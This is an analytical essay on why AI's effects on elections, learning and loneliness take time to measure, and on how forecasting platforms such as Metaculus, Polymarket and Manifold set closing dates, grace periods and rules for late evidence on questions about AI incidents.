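The first reviews came out within weeks of the US election. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case of AI use in the 2024 elections that WIRED had collected. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases, some of which involved candidates openly using AI to translate a speech. For each of the other 39, they estimated that similar content would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

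In January 2025, Stockwell told a committee of the UK Parliament that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute had found no conclusive evidence that AI had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024 (*Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*). *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reports that researchers confirmed 16 viral AI fakes in the UK election and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. In India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated content.

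This was late enough to judge the effect on results. Voting ends on a known day, and a fake that circulates afterwards can't change the count, so a judge only has to leave time for hidden campaigns to be discovered. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their list of cases may be incomplete. But Simon and Altay argue that fakes that swayed large numbers of voters would have left clear traces even in poor data, for example results that differed widely from opinion polls. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtler ones.

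Small effects on close elections may never be settled, however long we wait. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording that implicated the pro-European candidate in electoral fraud went viral. The pro-Russian candidate won, but it is unclear whether the recording made any difference, because many Slovaks already distrusted their institutions and sympathised with Russia.

Effects on trust continue after an election. Stockwell reports that some people could not tell whether election material was genuine, and that others wrongly accused a real British candidate of being fake because the candidate's profile picture looked AI-edited. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the conflict in Sudan, separates these effects into false beliefs caused by fakes and the rejection of true information that can follow when people suspect fakery. In December 2024, PolitiFact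 quoted the researcher Daniel Schiff as saying that deepfakes had seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties.

One wrongly doubted video probably does little harm, but doubts could accumulate over many elections. Simon and Altay think that doubt may instead make people choosier and more reliant on sources they consider authoritative. They cite a finding that alarming coverage of misinformation reduced trust in news on social media but increased trust in print news. They also note that trust in institutions had been declining for decades, so a further decline after 2024 would not by itself show that AI contributed.

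The 2024 reviews also cover a time when American campaigns spent almost nothing on AI-made advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) identified at least 164 such ads by 4 September 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that total spending had reached $137 million by 21 October and that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, puts the final figure at more than 3,000 times the amount for the 2024 cycle, which implies less than about $62,000 in 2024. Closer tracking may explain some of the increase, but surely not most of it.

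The forecast that AI fakes would disrupt the 2024 elections was wrong, and it was fair to say so within months. But we can infer little from the same evidence about an election with thousands of times more AI advertising, and even less about public trust. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes survey data in which election officials worry that AI content will undermine that trust. To measure trust itself, rather than officials' fears about it, researchers would have to ask the same voters the same questions over several elections, preferably starting before 2024.

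### How long studies of AI and learning last

There is much more experimental evidence on learning. The AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), published in November, is a Stanford review of research relevant to schools. By the end of June, the Hub had collected 1,686 papers. Walker, Fesler and colleagues judged that 52 of them, or 3%, could credibly test cause and effect. Many of the others were not designed to, such as descriptive studies and reviews. Of the 868 papers in the latest batch, 201 were randomised trials or used comparable designs, and 32 met the standard.

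The 52 studies vary greatly in length. The table shows some of those for which the review gives a duration.

| Students | Time using AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 91 university students in Germany | 20 minutes | weaker reasoning than with a search engine |
| About 1,000 high school students in Türkiye | four 90-minute sessions | exam scores without AI 17% lower, if the chatbot had no safeguards for learning |
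| 1,423 students aged about 12 to 14 in Sierra Leone | 8 weeks | maths scores 0.258 standard deviations higher |
| 28,833 undergraduates in Türkiye | one semester | slightly higher midterm scores, no significant effect on the final exam |
| About 19,000 school students in Brazil | one school year | better essays |

The longest period of use in the review is the school year in Brazil. The longest gap between using AI and taking a test was 45 days, in a trial with 85 Brazilian business students. Those who had prepared a presentation with ChatGPT scored lower on a surprise test than those who had used traditional materials. Other follow-up tests came after three days to a week. Walker and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't yet show whether AI produces lasting gains, and lasting losses are just as uncertain. The review's March edition, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez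 Claeys and colleagues, 2026), had already noted that much of the research covers short-term outcomes.

Longer studies of chatbots were hardly possible by June 2026, because ChatGPT had been out for less than four years. A child who started using it at eight would not yet have reached secondary school in many countries.

Short studies can still change minds about short-term effects. In January 2026, the economist David Deming argued that AI without guardrails harms learning. By November, after reviewing 75 studies for *The education of an AI skeptic*, Deming (2026) had become more optimistic, because 49 were broadly positive, 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. To check whether researchers were hiding unfavourable results, Deming looked at 14 studies with plans registered in advance. Nine were positive, almost the same share as in the full set. Fourteen studies are too few to settle the matter,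 since nine positive results are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 87%.

Even a perfect check for hidden results would not reveal slow harm. If AI reduced learning by 0.02 standard deviations for every year of use, the loss over an eight-week trial would be about 0.003. A thousand such trials could all miss it even if every result were published. Combining studies also cannot make up for their poor quality. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit that found serious flaws in meta-analyses of AI in education.

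### Two trials of AI companions

Walker and colleagues include two trials of AI for social and emotional support. In the longer one, Cachia and colleagues (2025) studied 486 students at three American universities for six weeks. Some used Flourish, an app that offers coaching conversations and exercises, and a comparison group did not. The app reduced loneliness and improved resilience, but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. In the other trial, Chan and colleagues (2026) had 134 university students either discuss their social dilemmas with an AI companion or write in a journal, every day for two weeks. The companions improved the students' confidence in social situations.

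These results count against the claim that AI companions make people lonelier right away. But both trials tested tools designed to improve wellbeing, and many people use companions designed for entertainment. Six weeks is also too short to test the more common worry that an always-available companion gradually replaces friends.

An AI companion could help at first and do harm later. Suppose it immediately reduces loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, but its users gradually see less of their friends, which increases loneliness by 0.02 a year. A six-week trial would find a reduction of 0.098. After five years the benefit would be gone, and after ten years users would be 0.1 standard deviations lonelier than if they had never started.

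A survey at a single point in time couldn't show whether AI companions make people lonelier. If users turned out to be lonelier than other people, the companions might be the cause, or lonely people might be more likely to want one. Simon and Altay add that even if more people say they have tried AI for companionship, that doesn't prove they have come to depend on it.

### What a longer window gains and loses

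Following people for longer gives a slow harm time to grow, but it also makes the comparison worse. Suppose a harm to learning grows by 0.02 standard deviations per year of use, and a trial can detect an effect of 0.1. By the usual convention, that means the trial has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true effect is 0.1, which requires about 3,100 students split into two equal groups. The harm would take five years of use to reach that size.

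Everyone in the first group uses AI from the start. If nobody in the comparison group ever does, the difference between the groups reaches 0.1 after five years. But if students in the comparison group take up AI at a steady rate until all of them use it after five years, they will have used it for two and a half years on average by then. The first group will be two and a half years ahead and will stay that far ahead.

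| Years since the start | Harm to the first group | Chance of detecting it if the comparison group never uses AI | Difference between groups if the comparison group takes up AI | Chance of detecting that difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 9% | 0.018 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 39% | 0.042 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.050 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.20 | over 99% | 0.050 | 29% |

After ten years, the first group has lost 0.20 and the comparison group 0.15. Both groups are worse off, but the study finds a difference of 0.05 and will probably report no significant effect, a problem that waiting longer doesn't solve.

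A longer window also gives other causes more time to affect the result. In a randomised trial, these affect both groups equally unless many people drop out, and more from one group than the other. Without random assignment, they can affect one group more even if nobody drops out. Suppose AI does no harm, but the students who choose to use it also sleep less and lose 0.02 a year as a result. A five-year study would probably find a significant loss, and researchers could easily blame AI for it. A one-year study would probably find no significant loss, whether the cause was AI or lack of sleep.

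The technology also changes during a long study. A five-year study that began when ChatGPT was first released would end in November 2027. By then its participants would have used several generations of models, and its result would average over all of them. A headmaster deciding whether to allow the newest model might learn more from an eight-week trial of that model.

Researchers can partly make up for a short window with a larger sample. To detect a loss of 0.02 after one year, while the comparison is still clean, they would need 25 times as many students, or about 78,000. The trial with 28,833 undergraduates in Türkiye shows that online courses can reach this order of magnitude. A larger sample helps only if the harm starts early and grows steadily, because no sample can reveal in the first year a harm that begins in the fourth.

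### Early indicators

Researchers can also avoid a long wait by measuring something that changes sooner. They could look at children's practice work to learn whether AI harms adults' reading, or at ads for junior jobs to study careers.

Such an indicator is valid if the whole effect of AI on the final outcome passes through it. Let Z be whether someone used AI, S the early indicator and Y the final outcome. The condition is

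P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

If an indicator is valid, then once we know its value, knowing whether the person used AI doesn't help us predict the outcome. For example, if practice grades are a valid indicator of exam results, students with the same practice grade should do equally well in the exam, whether or not they used AI in their practice. It isn't enough that students with good practice grades usually do well in exams, because that can be true of both AI users and non-users even if AI raises the grades without improving what students know.

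In a trial with high school students in Türkiye (Bastani and colleagues, 2025), students who practised with an ordinary chatbot got better grades during practice but did worse in the exam afterwards. Anyone who relied on the practice grades as an indicator would have got the direction of the effect wrong. Deming describes a similar case at Brown University, in a course that supposedly banned AI. Students averaged 96% in a take-home midterm and 49% in the supervised, in-person final. The two exams were different, and many students had dropped the course in between, so the gap doesn't measure learning loss precisely.

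Students' own impressions are also an unreliable measure of learning. In several trials in the Stanford review, students enjoyed learning with AI more, or found it took less effort, but did not learn more.

Some early indicators match later results better. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, an online maths platform. After the release of ChatGPT, older students spent less time on text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. Under supervision, their odds of solving the text problems also fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems, which suggests that they weren't just working more efficiently. (If a student used to get 80% right, a 25% fall in the odds means 75%.)

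Other indicators have not yet been shown to predict long-term harm. Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave teachers in Türkiye an AI tool for one semester. Their students became less motivated and confident, while average exam scores stayed the same. The drop in motivation could be an early sign of lower scores in later years, or it could have no further effect. Finding out requires waiting for the later scores at least once and comparing them with the earlier drop. Even then, the relationship might not hold for the next generation of tools. In the meantime, the safest indicators are those closest to the outcome, such as a test taken without AI several months after the last lesson.

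### When findings of little effect should count

Skeptics can object that predictions of slow harm are too easy to defend. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that people feared a wave of AI misinformation after GPT-2 in 2019, after Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 and again in 2024, and that it did not come. If the people who predicted that wave now say the harm will be slow, they may just be rescuing a failed forecast. Simon and Altay also give a reason to expect small effects in future elections. They cite a review of 40 field experiments on US political campaigning, which found an average effect of zero on how people vote in general elections. If campaigns persuade so few people, cheaper or more realistic messages may not persuade many more.

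This objection is right about forecasts of sudden disruption, but most findings of no effect are weak evidence against slow harm, as is a quiet period that the forecast allowed for. In the invented example, a one-year trial with a clean comparison has a 91% chance of finding no significant effect if the harm grows by 0.02 a year, and a 95% chance if there is no harm. One such finding favours "no harm" by only 1.04 to one, and ten together favour it by 1.5 to one. A single five-year trial that finds no significant effect favours it by almost five to one, about as much as 40 one-year trials with the same result.

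Analysts can learn more from the same studies by pooling the measured effects than by counting verdicts. If ten one-year trials find an average effect of zero, that favours "no harm" by nearly five to one. But the trials have to be long enough for some harm to appear. Ten eight-week trials with the same average would favour "no harm" by only 1.04 to one. Doubters can therefore be more confident after each careful study that lasts for years and finds no effect, but hardly more confident after one that lasts for weeks.

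A study can also put an upper limit on the harm, as the rule of three does for misuse. If the five-year trial measured an effect of zero with a clean comparison, its margin of error would be about 0.07, which would rule out a loss of more than about 0.014 a year. That result would refute a prediction of 0.02 a year but not a prediction of "slow harm" with no rate, which is a reason to ask for the rate at the start.

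Repeated measurements help distinguish a slow harm from no harm. If the harm grows with use, the gap between users and non-users should widen each year, and people who started earlier should be worse off. A lottery could decide which schools get an AI tool now and which get it two years later. The first group would still have two more years of use after every school had the tool, so a harm of 0.02 a year would leave a difference of 0.04. Detecting that difference would take nearly 20,000 students if the lottery assigned them individually, and more if it assigned whole schools.

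The ALEKS study suggests a design that still works when everyone uses AI, because it compares two kinds of problem instead of two groups of people. A pandemic or a change in phone use would probably affect performance on text and graph problems about equally, so neither would easily explain a growing gap between them. The gap would not show any harm that AI does to both skills, and it will fade as chatbots get better at reading graphs.

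Researchers could test trust similarly, by showing people genuine and fake videos every year. If AI is slowly eroding trust, people should reject a growing share of the genuine videos. If they are only becoming choosier, as Simon and Altay suggest, they should reject more of the fakes but keep accepting genuine videos from sources with a good record.

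## Setting a closing date, and how forecasting platforms handle one that comes too soon

A forecasting question involves three dates, which often differ: the last day to submit forecasts, the last day on which the event counts, and the day someone records the answer. If an event happens by the second date but nobody reports it until afterwards, the recorded answer depends on how long the platform waits before recording one and whether it will change it later.

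### Rules on four platforms

Metaculus requires writers to state the period in the text of the question. Its "close date" only ends forecasting, and its "resolution date" is the day it expects to record an answer. If a question asks when something will happen, the date of the event counts, even if Metaculus must wait for conclusive evidence to settle the question and award points. By the same principle, the hypothetical bank theft of November 2026 should count towards 2026 even if the press learns of it in June 2027.

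Metaculus can also change a verdict that was wrong given the information available at the time. But a "no" recorded in January 2027 would have been right given what was known then. Metaculus lets writers specify that later evidence will count, so a writer who wants this should say so in the question. For example, a question about an election can resolve on the first results, then resolve again if the final results differ.

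Good Judgment Open's *What percentage of venture capital dollars will go to US startups* (2021) was written to close before it could be resolved. It covered funding in 2022 for startups with only female founders and closed on 1 January 2023, but its text named data that the company Crunchbase was expected to publish later that year.

On Polymarket, where people trade on the answers to forecasting questions, anyone can propose a resolution by posting a bond, typically $750. Under the rules, "if you propose incorrectly or too early, you lose your entire bond". Others have two hours to dispute the proposal, and a second dispute leads to a vote. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of past rulings, describes a market on whether there would be another airline evacuation "before March". Someone proposed "No" shortly after midnight in New York on 1 March, when it was still February in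 Hawaii and the market had almost five hours left.

Some Polymarket questions have a separate deadline for the evidence. In one about a magnitude 7 earthquake, a quake before August counted if it appeared on the official list by 7 August. For executive orders, the evidence deadline is noon on the day after the event deadline, and a signed order that hasn't appeared in the Federal Register by then counts as "No".

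Manifold gives the most power to the market's creator, who chooses the closing date, can edit it, and can reopen a closed market. According to Manifold's guidance for moderators, if a creator resolves a market too early but probably correctly, moderators should ask the creator to undo the resolution, but let it stand if the creator refuses.

| | Metaculus | Polymarket | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
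| Forecasting stops | at least an hour before the resolution date | when the market resolves | on a date the creator chooses |
| Who records the answer | staff | anyone who posts a bond, subject to dispute | normally the creator |
| Late report of an event inside the window | counts while the question is unresolved; after that, staff decide | counts if it meets the market's deadline for evidence; doesn't undo a valid resolution | counts if the creator waits or undoes the verdict |
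| No fair answer exists | "Ambiguous" if the facts are unclear, "Annulled" if the question is flawed; no scores | each share pays $0.50 | "N/A" |
| Changing the question | staff may clarify it, but try not to change its meaning | clarifications can't change its "fundamental intent" | the creator can move the closing date, even after it has passed |

Manifold's flexibility helps when evidence comes late, but it would also let a creator keep a failing prediction alive.

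### AI questions whose evidence can come late

Manifold's question *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* is about whether an AI system will escape control and cause more than $100 million in damage in 2026. The incident must also be "publicly documented by December 31, 2026", so there is no grace period for evidence to appear after the window closes. If an incident happened on 20 December, investigators would have eleven days to establish the cause, add up the damage and publish their findings.

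One trader asked whether incidents from before the market opened would count if somebody uncovered them later, and was told that any incident in 2026 counts. This settles when the incident must happen but not when the evidence must appear, so traders could reasonably disagree about how the market should resolve if a 2026 incident comes to light in 2027. The market's 25% may therefore mix forecasts based on different readings of the rule.

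Two Metaculus questions about AI cyberattacks closed to forecasts on 31 December 2024. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Metaculus resolved it "no" 15 days after forecasting closed. It resolved the other question, about attacks using large language models, on the closing day. Forecasters gave both events a chance of 1% or less, so the haste probably did no harm. If they had given 40%, a "no" on the closing day would have been much riskier.

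Late evidence can also leave a question unsettled. In March 2020, during the conflict in Libya, a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone may have hunted down retreating soldiers on its own. NPR's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021) and Axios's *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reported this after a UN panel had described the attack. If a question had asked whether an autonomous weapon would kill someone in combat before 2021, a judge would have recorded "no" on 1 January 2021. Waiting another year would have allowed the judge to consider the UN report, but the report did not state explicitly that the drone had killed anyone, and it was unclear whether the drone had been operating autonomously. Metaculus would probably have had to resolve the question as "Ambiguous".

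A writer can avoid such disputes by asking about an announcement, which has a clear date. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021) required a statement from someone with the authority to make it. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of* requires a company to disclose that it believes hackers stole a model. But the answer then also depends on whether those involved are open about what happened. If hackers steal a model and the company keeps quiet, Manifold's question resolves "no". That is acceptable in a forecast about disclosure, but a reader could easily mistake it for a forecast about theft.

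### Several dates instead of one

A question can set a series of deadlines for the same event. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* did this for the end of each year from 2025 to 2030, counting each death as $10 million. In mid-2025, the probabilities for the six deadlines were 15%, 34%, 45%, 53%, 55% and 71%. A judge can learn something each year, and readers can see when traders expect such an incident.

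The series can also reveal careless forecasts. The last three figures imply a 4% chance of an incident in 2029 if none has happened before, but a 36% chance in 2030. Such a jump is hard to explain, so it probably reflects thin trading. The creator also planned for unclear cases. A comment they left on Manifold explains that one year could resolve "no", the next "N/A" because of a borderline incident, and the one after that "yes". This keeps one disputed incident from spoiling the whole series, but every date still needs its own allowance for late reports.

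Forecasters can also give a probability for every possible date. Metaculus' *When will a G-20 country field fully-autonomous* (2025) is about lethal weapons that AI operates without human involvement. The community's median was May 2031, and the middle half of the distribution ran from April 2029 to July 2037. The community also put 7.4% on "after January 2050", an option that means forecasters don't have to assume the event will happen before the question ends. If the weapons haven't appeared by April 2029, an analyst can score the quarter of the distribution that fell before then as wrong, without waiting until 2050. A distribution over dates doesn't resolve disagreements about whether a weapon is fully autonomous, and only 17 people had contributed to this one.

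Both approaches have a fixed last date, so the time remaining shrinks. *Introducing Rolling Question Formats* (2021), from the forecasting platform Foretell, points out that a 10% chance of a clash in the South China Sea by 30 September means something very different on 15 September than it does on 1 July. Foretell therefore started asking about "the next six months", moving the period forward every month. A rise in the forecast then means that forecasters see more danger.

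Rolling questions need careful scoring. A forecast made in month 1 covers months 2 to 7, and if nothing happens, Foretell scores it at the end of month 7. If the event happens in month 9, Foretell immediately scores the forecasts from months 3 to 8 as correct, although none of those six windows has ended. Calibration measured at that point will have surprisingly-early bias. The drone question used the same format with a one-year window, but an administrator voided it after five months, before any of its windows had ended.

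### Panels that judge before the outcome is known

According to Metaculus' *Question writing*, the platform rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Deciding whether AI caused a disaster would usually take longer. For its most important questions, Metaculus sometimes names a person or group, called a Resolution Council, whose decision is final. This helps with vague terms and difficult evidence, but the council still has to wait for the outcome.

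When an outcome is decades away, forecasters can be scored against other forecasters' predictions instead. In "reciprocal scoring", each forecaster also predicts the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters, and organisers reward those who come closest. *Save 2050* (2026) proposes a similar system in which forecasters get regular interim scores, based partly on how their predictions relate to other people's. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) belongs to the same line of research.

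Panels can give forecasters a reason to think hard about 2100 now. But if a panel is wrong about AI, its members can all score well by predicting one another's mistake. In one tournament on existential risks that used reciprocal scoring, the forecasters who scored best also gave the lowest probabilities of an AI catastrophe. This could mean that better forecasters worry less, or only that the top scorers knew what other forecasters thought.

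Panels might instead be checked against near-term events, but those may not settle much. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics and people worried about AI looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median pair of forecasts was 22.7 percentage points apart, and one of the best questions they found should close that gap by only about 1.2 points.

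### Choosing the dates for one question

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 we ask whether criminals will use a cloned voice or face to steal more than $100 million from one bank.

The definition should count the gross sum stolen, because later recoveries could otherwise turn a "yes" into a "no". The event happens on the day one group's thefts from the bank pass $100 million. We require a statement from the bank, a regulator, a prosecutor or a court that the voice or face was synthetic. The Fideuram fraud would meet the threshold but not yet the standard of evidence, because the use of a cloned voice is still unconfirmed.

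Next, we estimate two delays. The delay to harm is the time between criminals starting a scheme and taking $100 million, and it determines how long the event window should be. Suppose half of the schemes that reach $100 million do so within six months, and the delay follows an exponential distribution. Of the schemes that start on the window's first day and eventually reach $100 million, 75% would then do so within one year and 94% within two. We choose two years, so the event window ends on 31 December 2028.

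The reporting lag determines the grace period. If it is also exponential, with a median of m months, the grace period needed to catch a share q of events from the last day of the window is

g = m × log₂(1/(1 − q))

With a median of three months and a target of 95%, this comes to 3 × 4.32, or about 13 months. We therefore accept evidence until 31 January 2030, but only for thefts that had passed $100 million by the end of 2028.

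Thirteen months is a cautious choice, because most events would happen well before the last day. If the theft is equally likely on any day of the two years, a grace period of about five and a half months would be enough to count 95% of thefts overall. The longer period gives a theft in December 2028 a good chance of counting too.

We rarely know the median lag, and uncertainty about it makes the necessary grace period longer.

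| Median reporting lag | Grace needed to catch 95% of events from the last day | Share caught by 13 months of grace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13 months | 95% |
| 1.5, 3 or 6 months, equally likely | 17.5 months | 91% |
| 1, 3 or 9 months, equally likely | 25 months | 86% |
| 9 months | 39 months | 63% |

The middle estimate is three months in each of the first three rows, but slow cases add far more time than fast ones save. The public learned of the Fideuram fraud after about seven months. If the median is three months, about one fraud in five should take at least that long, so this case alone doesn't refute our estimate. But the frauds we know about tend to be the ones that came to light quickly, which is a reason to allow more than 13 months. And if 10% of such frauds never become public, no grace period can catch 95% of them.

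We also need interim dates, with a rule for what a judge may conclude on each. The last two columns below show the chance that a qualifying theft has happened, or will happen before the window ends, given that nobody has reported one. They assume that the median lag is three months, that every reported theft meets the standard of evidence immediately, and that the theft is equally likely on any day of the window.

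| Date | What a judge may record | If the forecast was 20% | If the forecast was 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2027 | "yes", or nothing | 14% | 73% |
| 31 December 2028 | "yes", or nothing; later thefts no longer count | 4% | 42% |
| 30 June 2029 | "yes", or a provisional "no" | 1% | 15% |
| 31 January 2030 | final answer | 0.2% | 3% |

A grace period is therefore most valuable when the forecast was high. On the last day of the window, someone who had good reason to say 80% should still see a 42% chance that the theft has happened. For the 20% forecast, even the final "no" has a 4% chance of being wrong if the median lag is really nine months.

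Finally, we state what would count as failure. Someone who claims that the theft is certain is wrong if no qualifying theft is on record by 31 January 2030. If they said 80%, a single "no" verdict isn't enough to show that they were wrong. "No" verdicts on two unrelated 80% forecasts would be better evidence, since there would be only a 4% chance of getting both if the forecasts were right.

### What a longer window costs

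This procedure takes 37 months to produce a result. A forecaster who waited for each result before making the next forecast would need about 31 years to learn from ten results. Hardly anyone who makes a forecast about 2050 will be able to try again after seeing the result.

Long windows also weaken traders' incentive to correct a wrong price. Suppose a market gives a disaster a 5% chance of happening within ten years, and a trader is certain that it won't happen. Buying "no" for 95 cents would return a dollar after ten years, a gain of about 0.5% a year. The trader could earn more in a savings account, so the price may stay wrong even if many traders know it is.

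Definitions can also become harder to apply over time. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a bet from 2016 on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly from cultured meat for less than $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, the two sides disagreed about what counted as a restaurant or as regular sales, and an arbiter had to decide.

Questions about AI are at least as vulnerable. A trader in the $1 billion market asked about a software failure caused by code that a chatbot had written. The creator replied on Manifold that if a human had reviewed, edited and submitted the code, it would be hard to fully blame AI, since nobody blames autocomplete for bugs. That reasoning is sensible while AI only makes suggestions, but it is harder to defend when AI writes the whole program and a human approves it after a glance. A question that runs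 to 2030 has to cover both situations. The question writer can name a panel to interpret old terms, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's views as well as the event.

Impatient forecasters are another problem, because an early "yes" brings their reward forward. *Time preference effects in forecasting* derives what they should do if they want the best discounted score. Let F(t) be the probability that a forecaster really gives the event by time t, T the time at which it happens (or the end of the question if it doesn't), and r the rate at which the forecaster discounts the future. The best probability to state is then

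G(t) = F(t) × E[exp(−rT) | T ≤ t] / E[exp(−rT)]

The best probability to state is never lower than the honest one, F(t). Suppose a forecaster is sure that an event will happen within 20 years and thinks every date equally likely. The honest probability for the first ten years is 50%, but with a discount rate of 5% a year, the best probability to state is 62%.

As expected, Metaculus forecasters overestimated the chance of events that could happen on any day before a deadline. When they gave these events a 25% chance, only 17.1% happened, compared with 23.2% of fixed-date events given the same chance. The difference remained when the analysis balanced the topics and compared each of 202 forecasters' results on the two kinds of event.

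A platform could remove this incentive by paying everyone on the same day, regardless of when the event happens. Forecasters would then discount every possible reward equally, so they would again do best by being honest. But few people will do careful research for a reward they won't receive until 2050.

### Accuracy over longer periods

The evidence on long-range accuracy is thin. One analyst studied 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record predictions on any topic. Predictions less than a year ahead had an average Brier score of 0.162, while those more than five years ahead averaged 0.140, which is better because lower scores mean greater accuracy.

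People chose their own questions and gave more extreme probabilities on the long-range ones, so the better long-range scores don't show that the distant future is easier to predict. If the forecasts had been perfectly calibrated, the scores would have been 0.138 for the short range and 0.118 for the long range. The actual scores were worse by about the same amount, 0.024 and 0.022.

Only 1,369 of the predictions, or 3%, had horizons of more than five years. Many of these were probably not independent, because 76 people made two-thirds of all the predictions on the site, and an event like the pandemic can upset many forecasts at once. The same analyst found few resolved questions on Metaculus with horizons that long. This evidence is therefore not much of a guide to a forecast about AI in 2050.

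On PredictionBook, events also happened less often than people expected, especially over long periods. Impatience for points is an unlikely cause, because the site had no rankings or prizes. People may have been reluctant to give a low probability to something that sounded plausible and had years to happen. The analyst also measured the horizon from the prediction to its resolution, which could contribute to the pattern. A ten-year prediction that came true and was resolved after two years would count as short-range, leaving too many failures in the long-range group.

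### Whether more time rescues failed predictions

People who doubt warnings about AI can object that waiting longer to judge these predictions protects the people who make them. If a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster can blame late reports, ask for a longer window and never admit a mistake.

A fair objection to moving a deadline is that it can make forecasters look more accurate even though they know nothing more. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, and a forecaster predicts it will happen next year. If they extend the deadline by a year each time it is about to pass without the event, up to four times, the chance that the prediction comes true rises from 10% to 41%.

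A grace period fixed in advance allows time for late reports without counting events after the deadline. Take the same event, with a 10% chance of happening within a one-year window and a median reporting lag of three months. A judge would record "yes" 6.6% of the time on the closing day and 9.8% of the time 13 months later. Accurate reports can't raise the figure above 10%, however long the judge waits. A longer wait does give people more time to reinterpret old incidents, so the writer also has to fix the standard of evidence in advance.

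Many questions have no grace period, and people will argue about late evidence. We can then ask whether the evidence shows that the event happened inside the window. A bank that discovers in March 2029 that $100 million was stolen from it in November 2028 can point to dated transfers. Counting that theft corrects the resolution, if the rules allow it. Someone who only thinks such a theft is bound to happen soon is making a new prediction. They should accept the "no", state a new deadline and probability, and let both forecasts count towards their record.

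The platforms already refuse to score some predictions that can't fail. Metaculus may annul a question that has no clear way to resolve "no". Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* gives "Will all humans die by AI?" as an example of a question that can never resolve, which moderators may therefore exclude from the rankings. Nobody would be left to record a "yes", and without a deadline the question can't resolve "no".

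A "no" at the deadline means only that the event hasn't happened yet. In Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, traders bet on when such an AI will kill at least a million people. If it hasn't happened by 1 January 2100, the answer will be "Never", which traders put at 22%. Someone who expects the disaster in 2120 would have to bet on "Never" to be paid, so "Not before 2100" would be a more accurate label.
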